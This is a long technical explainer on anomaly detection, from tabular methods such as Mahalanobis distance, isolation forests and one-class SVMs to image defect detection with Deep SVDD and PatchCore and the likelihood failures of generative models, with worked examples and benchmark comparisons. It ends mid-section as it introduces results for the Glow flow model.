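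Suppose the temperature has a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 5, and the pressure has a mean of 200 kPa and a standard deviation of 10. Their correlation is 0.8, because the pump runs hotter when it works against a higher pressure. A reading of 65 °C and 190 kPa is only one standard deviation from the mean in each column, so a separate limit on each column would not flag it. But a hot pump with low pressure is rare in this table, and it might mean a leak.

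### Density: Mahalanobis distance and kernel density estimation

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a row $x$ is from the mean $\mu$, and corrects for the spread of each column and the correlations between them:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. For the suspicious reading, $D^2$ is 10. For 65 °C and 210 kPa, which is just as far from the mean in each column, it is 1.1. If the readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 0.7% of them have a $D^2$ above 10, and 57% have one above 1.1. (Researchers also use this distance on the internal features of image classifiers.)

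A single mean is a poor summary if the pump has two normal states. Suppose it spends half its time idle at about 20 °C and half running at about 60 °C. The mean is then 40 °C, so a reading of 40 °C gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though the pump is almost never at that temperature.

Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on every training row and averaging the bumps:

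$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x - x_i).$$

$K_h$ is usually a bell curve of width $h$, and the anomaly score is $-\log \hat p(x)$. A reading of 40 °C is far from every bump, so it scores high. If $h$ is too small, ordinary new readings fall between the bumps, and if it is too large, the two states merge into one. The method also needs far more rows as the number of columns grows. If we divide each column into ten ranges, two columns give 100 cells to fill with data, and ten columns give ten billion.

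### Reconstruction: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the rows vary most. A PCA detector keeps the first few directions, rebuilds each row from its position along them, and uses the squared error as the anomaly score.

With the pump's columns rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the main direction is temperature and pressure rising together, which accounts for 90% of the variance. A detector that keeps only that direction rebuilds the reading of 65 °C and 190 kPa as 60 °C and 200 kPa, with a squared error of 2. It rebuilds the reading of 65 °C and 210 kPa with no error. It also rebuilds a reading of 80 °C and 240 kPa with no error, because that reading lies exactly along the main direction, even though both values are four standard deviations too high. The Mahalanobis distance would catch this reading, since its $D^2$ is 17.8.

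### Distance: nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

The k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) scores a row by its distance to the $k$th nearest training row or by its average distance to the nearest $k$. It makes no assumption about the shape of the normal data, but it uses the same standard of closeness in dense and sparse regions.

Suppose the idle pump's temperature readings run from 19.5 to 20.5 °C in steps of 0.1, and the running pump's from 50 to 70 °C in steps of 2. A new reading of 21.5 °C is odd for an idle pump, while 61 °C is normal for a running one. With $k=2$, their average distances to the nearest readings are 1.05 and 1.0, so kNN gives them nearly the same anomaly score.

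The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours. It starts from a "reachability distance", the larger of two numbers: the distance from $x$ to its neighbour $y$, and the distance from $y$ to $y$'s own $k$th neighbour. This stops tiny gaps between rows from producing huge densities. The local density $\ell(x)$ is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $x$ to its $k$ neighbours, and

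$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{\text{average } \ell(y) \text{ over the neighbours } y \text{ of } x}{\ell(x)}.$$

The reading of 21.5 °C has a LOF of 7.0, and the reading of 61 °C has a LOF of 1.0.

### A boundary: the one-class SVM and support vector data description

The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed around 2000, draws a single boundary around the normal data without estimating a density. It maps each row $x_i$ to a list of features $\phi(x_i)$ and looks for a flat surface that separates most rows from the origin, as far from the origin as possible:

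$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Here $w$ sets the direction of the surface, $\rho$ sets its offset, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which row $i$ falls on the wrong side. The features appear only through a kernel $k(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$, so nobody has to compute them. With the usual choice, $k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, the kernel is near 1 for similar rows and near 0 for very different ones. The score of a new row is

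$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and none is larger than $1/(\nu n)$. A positive score means that $x$ is outside the boundary.

The parameter $\nu$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the cap on the weights. Every training row outside the boundary has the maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most $\nu n$ rows can be outside. Rows well inside have zero weight and don't affect the boundary. The rows with positive weights are the support vectors, and there must be at least $\nu n$ of them for the weights to add up to 1. With 1,000 rows and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 training rows are outside and at least 50 are support vectors. At $\nu = 1$ every row has the same weight, and the weighted sum of kernels is proportional to a kernel density estimate.

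Support vector data description, which David Tax and Robert Duin proposed at about the same time, finds the smallest ball that contains most of the rows:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \nu n R^2 + \sum_i e_i, \qquad e_i = \max\big(0,\; \lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\big).$$

Here $c$ is the ball's centre, $R$ is its radius, and $e_i$ is zero for a row inside the ball and grows with the distance of a row outside it.

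With the kernel above, $k(x,x) = 1$ for every row, so they all lie at distance 1 from the origin in feature space. A ball and a flat surface then cut off the same region, so the two methods give the same boundary. A later neural version learns the features instead of using a fixed kernel.

### Isolation forests

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. It doesn't measure density or distance directly. It cuts the table at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a row from the others, which is usually few for an anomaly. To build one tree, the algorithm does the following:

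1. Draw a random sample of rows, typically 256.
2. Pick a random column, and a random value between that column's minimum and maximum.
3. Send the rows below that value to the left branch and the rest to the right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each branch until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

A forest contains a hundred or more trees. The path length $h(x)$ is the number of cuts a row passes through in one tree, and the score depends on its average over the trees:

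$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}.$$

$H(m)$ is the harmonic number $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, and $c(n)$ is the average path length for a typical tree of $n$ rows. For $n = 256$, $c$ is about 10.24. A row with an average path of 4 scores 0.76, one with an average path of 12 scores 0.44, and one whose average path equals $c(n)$ scores 0.5. For 256 rows, the original algorithm stops at depth 8 and adds $c(m)$ to the path length if $m$ rows are still together. Ten rows still together at that depth therefore each have a path length of about 11.9.

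The method was popular for years before anyone worked out exactly what it computes. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proved that it does detect geometrically isolated points. For a single column of sorted values $x_1 < \dots < x_n$ and no depth limit, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected path length:

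$$E[h(x_i)] = \sum_{k<i}\frac{g_k}{x_i-x_k} + \sum_{k>i}\frac{g_{k-1}}{x_k-x_i}.$$

Here $g_k$ is the gap between $x_k$ and the next higher value, and the two sums count the cuts to the left and right of $x_i$. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, the expected path of the 7 is 1.6, the shortest of the five. If we add 10, 11, 12 and 13, the 7 is still 3 away from its nearest neighbours, but isolating it now takes cuts on both sides, and its expected path doubles to 3.2. The expected path of the 1 is only 2.9, so the forest ranks the 1, an ordinary value at the edge, as more anomalous than the isolated 7 in the middle. kNN with $k = 2$ still ranks the 7 first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive than kNN to anomalies in the middle of the data, but depend less on a well-chosen parameter.

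Each cut uses only one column, which causes a further problem when there are several. In *Extended Isolation Forest*, Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) plotted the scores for two round clusters centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The scores were low in the clusters, but also near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data, so an anomaly there could pass as normal. These "ghost" clusters appear where cuts that divide one cluster extend across the plane and cross those that divide the other. Hariri and colleagues removed most of the effect by cutting at random angles, with no appreciable increase in running time.

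### Units, irrelevant columns and hidden anomalies

Suppose an engineer stores the pump's pressure in pascals instead of kilopascals. The pressure's standard deviation is now 10,000, compared with 5 for temperature. If two readings differ by 10,000 Pa, also differing by 40 °C increases the distance between them by only 0.08. The pump could overheat badly without kNN or LOF detecting it. PCA, the one-class SVM and kernel density estimation with a single width have the same problem. Ruff and colleagues describe it as features with wide ranges "masking" anomalies.

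The usual remedy for columns in different units is to rescale them all first, but one faulty reading can spoil the rescaling. If a broken sensor once recorded a pressure a thousand times too high, mapping the minimum to 0 and the maximum to 1 squeezes all the genuine pressures into a tiny range. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on the units because it divides by the spread, and the isolation forest doesn't because it draws its cuts between the minimum and maximum. The isolation forest can still waste many cuts on the empty range below an extreme value.

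Rescaling makes the problem of irrelevant columns worse, because it gives them as much influence as useful ones. If the columns are independent, follow bell curves and have a standard deviation of 1, each adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two normal rows. A hundred irrelevant columns add 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. A fault that shifts one useful column by five standard deviations adds only 25, so ordinary variation can hide it. An isolation forest picks columns at random, so with one useful column among 101, a path of eight cuts uses it about 8% of the time. The Mahalanobis distance requires estimating more than 5,000 variances and covariances for a table that wide.

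Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ADBench*, a large comparison of detectors for tables. They added columns of random noise, up to 50% of the number of input columns. Methods trained with no labels or only some lost up to 10% of their AUROC. Classifiers trained with full labels lost at most 5%, because they learn from the labels which columns to ignore.

The training table may already contain anomalies, which is the hardest problem to notice. Suppose 5% of rows come from a fault that shifts a reading by ten standard deviations. These rows shift the mean towards the faulty readings and more than double the estimated standard deviation, so the fault is now only four standard deviations from the mean. If enough faulty rows vary in the same direction, PCA includes that direction among its main components and reconstructs the rows well. A one-class SVM with $\nu = 0.01$ can leave at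 most 1% of rows outside its boundary, so at least four-fifths of the faults must be inside.

kNN and LOF can miss faults of the same kind because these faults lie close to each other. Ting (2010), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, gives an example with 20 anomalies in a tight cluster and 1,000 normal points spread over a wide area. Both distance and density rank the anomalies as more normal than the normal points. Ting warns that credit-card fraudsters could exploit this by making many similar transactions in quick succession.

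*Isolation-based anomaly detection* explains how sampling helps an isolation forest find anomalies that are clustered together. If a table of 10,000 rows contains 200 similar faults, a random sample of 256 rows contains about five of them, and a few cuts are often enough to separate such a small group.

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, measured the effect on 47 of the ADBench tables. They trained each detector once on normal rows only and once on a mixture that contained each table's usual share of anomalies. These are the average AUROCs:

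| Detector | Normal rows only | Anomalies mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| LOF | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| PCA | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| One-class SVM | 0.756 | 0.701 |

kNN is the best of the five methods on clean data, but the isolation forest is the best on mixed data because its score drops by only 0.03. People often don't know which column of the table applies to their own data.

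### ADBench in 2022

ADBench compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, seven used some, and nine were ordinary classifiers trained to recognize anomalies as a class. Ten of the datasets came from images and text that a neural network had converted into columns of numbers.

None of the fourteen unsupervised methods was statistically better than the others overall. Some deep methods, including the neural version of support vector data description, did worse than shallow ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to the deep methods' many settings, which are hard to choose without labels.

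The result looks less like a tie when the anomalies are all of one kind. Han and colleagues fitted a model to the normal rows of real datasets and used it to generate four types of anomaly:

- LOF was best at finding local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with nearby rows.
- kNN was best for global anomalies, which are spread over the whole range of the data.
- kNN was also best when each column looked normal but the usual relation between columns was missing, as with the hot pump at low pressure.
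- The one-class SVM was best for anomalies that form a cluster of their own, where LOF did poorly.

For every type of anomaly except clusters, the best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels. Knowing what kind of fault to expect therefore helps an engineer choose a method, though one who has never seen the pump fail may not know.

### Newer comparisons, and pretrained models

Later work suggests that ADBench is a rather narrow test. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) point out that kNN came second among more than twenty methods on ADBench, just behind a detector inspired by image-generating diffusion models. They show that a version of this detector ranks rows exactly as the average squared distance to their nearest neighbours does. Both methods work well when anomalies look like normal rows with noise added to every column, and Ding and colleagues infer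 that many ADBench anomalies do. The benchmark also contains near-duplicate datasets, and one dataset has only ten anomalies. Bershtman and Cohen found that its official code copies rows in the twelve smallest datasets before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test rows in those datasets have an exact copy in the training set.

MacrOData contains 2,446 datasets. In 790, the anomalies are real events such as fraud or equipment failure. In another 856, they are rows from the rarer classes of a classification table, and the other 800 datasets are synthetic. Ding and colleagues trained 14 detectors on normal rows only and ranked the detectors on each dataset by the area under the precision-recall curve.

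OutFormer, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, had the best average rank, 4.84. It takes a whole new table as input and scores the rows in one pass, without further training or tuning. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, a classical density method, was almost level at 4.88 but much slower. TabPFN-OD came third with 5.22. It uses TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict one column of a table from the others, and adds up the prediction errors over all the columns. LOF had an average rank of 6.20 and kNN 6.68, both ahead of every deep method that needed training on each dataset. The one-class SVM was at 8.15 and the isolation forest at 9.56, ahead of only two deep methods.

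The pretrained models' lead is probably real, but the benchmark may exaggerate it. Some of the synthetic datasets come from Gaussian mixtures, like those used to pretrain FoMo-0D, another pretrained detector. The comparison also averages each classical method's results over a range of settings. This is fair for users who have no labels to tune with, but it understates how well a method can perform with good settings.

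The isolation forest's poor result came in a test that trained only on normal rows, which takes away its advantage. In Bershtman and Cohen's test with mixed data, it beat every other existing method, including the deep ones and two based on TabPFN.

Only the paper's own two methods, ZEN and FOCUS, did better. ZEN applies kNN, one of the oldest shallow models, to the deep features that TabPFN computes internally for each row. kNN on these features alone achieved an AUROC of 0.741 on mixed data, hardly more than the 0.739 it achieved on the raw columns. ZEN reached 0.797 by also repeating the calculation on random halves of the columns, giving TabPFN some artificial rows for comparison, and giving less weight to training rows that are far from their own neighbours. FOCUS, a version that also adjusts TabPFN to each table, reached 0.800. On clean data, FOCUS had the highest average AUROC, at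 0.859, but plain kNN had a better average rank. In November 2026, *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* still described isolation forests, kNN, LOF and one-class SVMs as competitive baselines.

MacrOData has problems with duplicates too. Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, checked the 690 public datasets with real-world anomalies and found that 355 have rows that appear in both the training and test sets. In 137 of them, at least one test anomaly is identical to a normal training row. No detector that uses only the table can separate identical rows, but this usually has little effect on the overall score, since the highest achievable AUROC is still at least 0.99 in all but 29 datasets.

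Repeated rows have a larger effect on the comparison between detectors. When Deng counted each distinct row once instead of counting every copy, the AUROC of a typical classical detector changed by 0.05 or more on 50 to 61 datasets, and a different one of the four detectors scored best on 30. It isn't obvious which count is right. Five hundred identical transactions could be 500 ordinary purchases, one purchase that a faulty database query copied, or an attack that replays the same payment.

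A few labels can improve detection more than a better unsupervised method. In ADBench, most methods designed for partial labels beat the best unsupervised method with only 1% of the training anomalies labelled, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10%. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that pretrained models generally beat older methods even with a single labelled anomaly, and that their lead grew with more labels.

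## Deep one-class networks and autoencoders: finding defects in images of manufactured goods

A camera photographs every bottle on a production line, and a program has to pick out the broken ones. The factory has plenty of pictures of intact bottles but few of broken ones, and nobody can list every way a bottle might break. The program therefore learns only from pictures of intact bottles.

MVTec Software published the standard test for this problem, MVTec AD, in 2019. It has 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five textures, such as carpet and wood. All 3,629 training images show products without defects (*A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry*, 2023), and the other 1,725 images are for testing. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports 73 types of defect. Each image of a defective product has a map that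 marks the defective pixels.

### Why distances between pixels mislead

A detector designed for tables can treat an image as one long row, with a column for each pixel. In a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a scratch that darkens 100 pixels by 0.5 adds 25 to the squared distance from an image of a defect-free item. A lamp that brightens the whole image by 0.05 adds about 125, because the change repeats over 50,176 pixels. A bottle that stands slightly further to the left can also change the distance more than the scratch does.

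Pixel distance can make a damaged image look more normal than an undamaged one. Suppose two sharp images have two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 2, but the squared distance from either one to the blurred image (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.5. In their review, Ruff and colleagues ran kernel density estimation on handwritten digits and got an AUROC of 0.08 for one kind of blur, which means a blurred digit had a lower anomaly score than an undamaged one 92% of the time.

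Defects that change the meaning of an image are harder still to detect. Suppose a tray should hold one red cap and one green cap, but holds two red ones. Neither cap is damaged, and the tray's pixels may differ less from those of a correct tray than the pixels of two correct trays differ from each other. A later dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, includes such "logical" defects, where parts are missing or misplaced, as well as scratches and dents.

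### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder $f$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder $g$ rebuilds the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the squared error on sound images as small as possible, and the same error then serves as the anomaly score:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2.$$

An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the two networks have to learn what defect-free products have in common. When a product is scratched, the decoder ideally draws an unbroken surface in place of the scratch. The reconstruction error is then large at the scratch, so an inspector can see where it is. If both networks are linear, the best autoencoder keeps the same directions as PCA.

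The method fails when the autoencoder reconstructs the defect too. It trains only on images without defects, so training never penalizes it for copying one. An autoencoder with no compression can copy its input exactly, and every image then has an error of zero. An autoencoder that keeps no information about its input can at best output the average training image. The right amount of compression is somewhere in between and is hard to find without examples of defects.

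An autoencoder can rebuild some anomalies well even with a tight bottleneck. Ruff and colleagues cite one trained on handwritten digits that could rebuild an all-black image well. In the pump example, PCA also rebuilt an extreme reading perfectly.

### Deep SVDD and its collapse

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a network for anomaly detection directly, instead of for compression. In *Deep One-Class Classification* they introduced Deep SVDD, the neural version of support vector data description. Instead of fitting a ball around fixed kernel features, it learns the features $\phi$ by pulling them towards a centre $c$:

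$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^\ell\rVert^2.$$

$W^\ell$ contains the weights of layer $\ell$, and the second term keeps them small. The anomaly score of a new image is the squared distance between the network's output and $c$. To map all images of intact products close to one point, the network has to discard their differences, but ideally it still maps an image of a broken bottle far from $c$. Another version also learns a radius and leaves at most a share $\nu$ of the training images outside it, as in the kernel method.

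But the network can also reach the centre by ignoring the image altogether. Suppose one layer computes

$$z^\ell = \sigma(W^\ell z^{\ell-1} + b^\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is its activation function and $b^\ell$ is its bias, a constant that it adds for every input. If $W^\ell = 0$, the output is $\sigma(b^\ell)$ for every image. The later layers then receive a constant, and training can adjust $b^\ell$ and the later weights until the final output is exactly $c$. The first term of the objective is now zero, its lowest possible value. So is every anomaly score, including those of broken bottles. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

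A network with one input shows how removing the bias helps. Let $\phi(x) = wx + b$, with the centre at 2 and training inputs of 1 and 2. Without weight decay, the best solution is $w = 0$ and $b = 2$, which gives every input a score of 0. Without $b$, the best weight is 1.2, and the training outputs are 1.2 and 2.4. An input of 10 then gives an output of 12 and a score of 100, so the detector can distinguish it from the training inputs. If the centre were at 0, the best weight would still be 0 and every input would score 0.

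Ruff and colleagues derived three restrictions:

- The network must have no bias terms.
- The designer must fix the centre before training, away from the output that the network gives when all its weights are zero. They used the average output for some training images at the start.
- The activation functions must have no upper or lower bound other than zero. A sigmoid, for example, never exceeds 1. With a weight of 50, inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 both give outputs above 0.9999, and the next layer can use this near-constant as a bias.

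These rules exclude bias terms and bounded activations, which many networks use. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) added a penalty based on injected noise, which made it possible to use both again. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first weakness of the original method, and argues that a centre chosen by rule of thumb is not the best one.

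Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the learned features are useful. Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by training on one class of images at a time and treating the other nine as anomalies. On handwritten digits, its average AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.913 for the kernel version and 0.897 for an autoencoder. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it was only 0.648, the same as the kernel version and just below kernel density estimation, at 0.649. The shallow methods did best on classes such as frogs and deer, whose photographs tend to have similar overall colours.

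### Nine detectors on the same images

The review by Ruff and colleagues compared nine shallow and deep detectors on all fifteen MVTec AD categories. It also tested them on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and added stripes. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | MVTec AD | Damaged digits |
|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | 0.879 | 0.692 |
| AnoGAN | 0.775 | 0.959 |
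| PCA | 0.763 | 0.777 |
| Kernel PCA | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Support vector data description | 0.687 | 0.740 |
| Minimum-volume ellipsoid | 0.655 | 0.628 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| Autoencoder | 0.631 | 0.899 |
| Gaussian | 0.623 | 0.806 |

AnoGAN trains a network to generate normal images, then scores a new image by how closely the network can reproduce it. AnoGAN detected damaged digits best, followed by the autoencoder. On photographs of real products, the autoencoder did worse than plain PCA. Its AUROC was 0.368 for carpet and 0.350 for zippers, both worse than chance. The ranking also varied between products. For screws, AnoGAN had an AUROC of 0.996 and support vector data description had 0.086.

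The deep one-class detector was the best of the nine detectors on nine of the fifteen products. It took features from VGG16, a network already trained on other images, and rescaled them to remove their correlations. Distance from the centre after this rescaling is a Mahalanobis distance, one of the oldest shallow scores. Unlike Deep SVDD, which its name suggests, the detector did not train a network on the products. The autoencoder and AnoGAN learned their features from a few hundred photographs of each product and did much worse.

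Pretrained features are useful only if they respond to the relevant change. For the digits, the deep one-class detector used features from a network trained to recognise letters. Its AUROC was 0.137 for changes in brightness and 0.174 for fog. Brightness doesn't affect which letter an image shows, so the network may have learned to ignore it.

### Right for the wrong reason

Kernel density estimation was one of the weakest methods overall, yet it had the highest AUROC for wood, at 0.947, which is odd for a method that compares raw pixels. Ruff and colleagues investigated this result with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its input pixels.

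Kernel density estimation isn't a neural network, but they could rewrite its score as one:

$$s(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \left(\gamma\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2 + \log n\right).$$

The first layer computes the distance from the new image $x$ to each of the $n$ training images $x_j$. The second takes a smooth minimum of these distances, so the closest training images count most. The squared distance is a sum over pixels, so the technique can assign each pixel its share of the score.

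One test image showed a plank with a liquid stain. The explanation attributed most of the anomaly score to the vertical grain running through the whole picture, not to the stain. In this test set, defective planks happened to have grain that raised the score. Ruff and colleagues compare the detector to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. If the factory bought wood with a different grain, the detector could fail even if the defects stayed the same.

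They then changed the kernel, in effect blurring the images horizontally, which weakens the vertical grain but leaves the stain. The AUROC dropped to 0.87, which they consider a more realistic estimate. The change only partly fixed the problem, as the similarity between the explanations and the true defect maps rose from 0.34 to just 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match.

A detector can have the same problem even with a perfect score. In one set of damaged digits, a stripe of pixels along each side had inverted colours, and three detectors found practically all of these digits. The explanations showed that kernel density estimation responded to the stripes but also to parts of the digit, the deep one-class detector responded to vertical edges, and the autoencoder responded to the stripes, the digit and the corners of the image. The three would probably behave differently with another kind of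 damage.

### PatchCore

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) used pretrained features in a different way in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. Their method, PatchCore, compares small patches instead of whole images, so a scratch no longer has to stand out against thousands of ordinary pixels elsewhere. It works as follows:

1. Pass each sound image through a network trained on ImageNet, without changing the network. For a 224 × 224 image, the layers that PatchCore uses give a grid of 28 × 28 positions, or 784 patches.
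2. Average the features at each position with those of its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square. This gives each patch some context and makes it less sensitive to small movements.
3. Store the resulting vectors in a memory bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a typical product needs some 200,000 of them.
4. Shrink the bank by repeatedly choosing the vector that is farthest from all those already chosen, until it has, for example, 1% of the original number.
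5. For a new image, find the distance from each patch to its nearest vector in the bank. The largest of these distances is the basic anomaly score.

If $\phi_p(x)$ is the feature vector of patch $p$ and $M$ is the memory bank, the basic score is

$$s(x) = \max_p \min_{m \in M} \lVert \phi_p(x) - m \rVert.$$

PatchCore is a nearest-neighbour detector on deep features. The full version also raises the anomaly score if the nearest stored patch is far from other stored patches, since such a patch is rare even in defect-free products. The individual patch distances form a map of where the defect is likely to be.

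Step 4 chooses distant vectors because a random sample could miss a rare but normal feature, such as the edge of a label, and every undamaged bottle with that feature might then trigger an alarm. With farthest-first selection, reducing the bank to 1% of its size lowered AUROC by only about 0.001 and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) combines smaller summaries as the images arrive, so the full bank never has to fit in memory. It also adjusts the distances for correlations between features.

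PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD, and 0.996 with three networks and larger images. Roth and colleagues report that the basic version misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, but they chose the threshold using the test labels, which a factory wouldn't have. These scores were a breakthrough in 2021, but they left so little room for improvement that MVTec AD is no longer much use for telling which new method is better.

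A patch in a new image can match a stored patch from any position. This helps when products lie at different angles, but an undamaged part in the wrong place may also match a stored patch. In the tray with two red caps, every patch might have a close match.

### How much do the pretrained features contribute?

The nine-detector comparison suggests that pretrained features matter more than a sophisticated anomaly method, since a simple distance on VGG16 features beat networks trained on the products themselves. Roth and colleagues' experiments complicate that conclusion. They ran three methods on features from the same pretrained network, a WideResNet-50:

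| Method | How it scores an image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | distance between features averaged over the whole image | 0.853 |
| PaDiM | Mahalanobis distance, with a separate mean and covariance at each position | 0.954 |
| PatchCore, 1% of the bank | distance to the nearest stored patch from any position | 0.990 |

The methods used the same network, but the best and worst scores differed by 0.137. SPADE loses small defects when it averages over the image. It also relies on the network's last layer, where the features are most specialised for ImageNet's classes, whereas PatchCore uses middle layers. Part of the gap therefore comes from choosing better features rather than from a better way of measuring distance.

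A detector can score well without pretraining. PatchSVDD, which learns its patch features only from images of defect-free products, had an AUROC of 0.921, higher than SPADE's but well below PatchCore's. Comparing patches seems to account for much of the improvement, and pretraining for much of the rest.

Roth and colleagues say that PatchCore's usefulness depends on how well the pretrained features transfer to the new images. For videos of pedestrians, which look more like ImageNet photographs than images of screws do, they switched to deeper layers. A factory with X-ray images or an unusual sensor can't assume that either choice of layers will work.

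### MVTec AD 2 and changed lighting

MVTec AD 2 (2025) is a harder test with eight kinds of product, including glass vials that bend light and reflective sheet metal. Each product appears under at least four lighting conditions. *SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition based on the dataset, reports that mainstream methods score below 30% on cans and rice.

It also reports that the AU-PRO of one method, MSFlow, fell by 51.1% when the test mixed several kinds of lighting. AU-PRO measures how fully a detector covers each defective region, here using only thresholds at which the detector wrongly marks at most 5% of defect-free pixels. This is a stricter test than deciding whether an image contains a defect.

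*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) gives more detail for a newer method. INP-Former also relies on reconstruction, but it rebuilds pretrained features instead of pixels. It uses a few "prototypes" of normal appearance that it extracts from the test image itself. This leaves less opportunity to copy a defect. The following table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, compared with regular lighting:

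| Lighting | AUROC, 1 prototype | AUROC, 6 prototypes | AU-PRO, 1 prototype | AU-PRO, 6 prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Underexposed | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 (vials only) | +6.7 | +12.0 | −8.9 | −13.2 |

Dim light did more harm than bright light. The numbered shifts are harder to interpret, because the same number can stand for different lighting in different products, and each model was trained only once. Oddly, with six prototypes, the model got better at telling defective vials from sound ones but worse at locating the defects. It may have been relying on something other than the defects in those images, as kernel density estimation did with the wood.

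These losses are smaller than MSFlow's, but the two tests measure different things, because the INP-Former comparison calculates each AUROC within a single lighting condition. If a dim lamp raises every product's anomaly score by 5, that AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold set under the old lighting could reject every sound bottle on the line. Mixing the conditions reveals this problem because AUROC then also compares sound bottles in dim light with defective ones in normal light.

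Another benchmark, M²AD, contains 120 photographs of each specimen, taken from different angles and under different lights. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) deliberately keeps the dark images and bright reflections, and proposes combining the frames to judge each specimen. A scratch hidden by glare from one lamp may be easy to see under another. Even with combined frames, a factory that replaces its lamps needs new photographs of sound products to recalibrate the threshold.

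## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their training data

If an anomaly is a point where normal data are unlikely to fall, the most direct detector estimates the density of normal images and flags any image with a low estimated density. Christopher Bishop proposed this as a safeguard for neural networks in 1994. Kernel density estimation on raw pixels is too crude for photographs, but by 2018 neural networks could model images well enough to generate realistic new ones. Many researchers expected these generative models to make good detectors.

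### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested three kinds of generative model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats the autoencoder's short list of numbers as random, which allows it to approximate an image's density. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and training makes those numbers resemble independent draws from a standard bell curve. It gives the density exactly:

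$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Here $p_Z$ is the bell-curve density. The last term, called the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $f$ doubles all distances along a line, the density of $x$ is twice that of $f(x)$.

The density that a model gives an image is called the image's likelihood. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. These are the averages for a flow called Glow:

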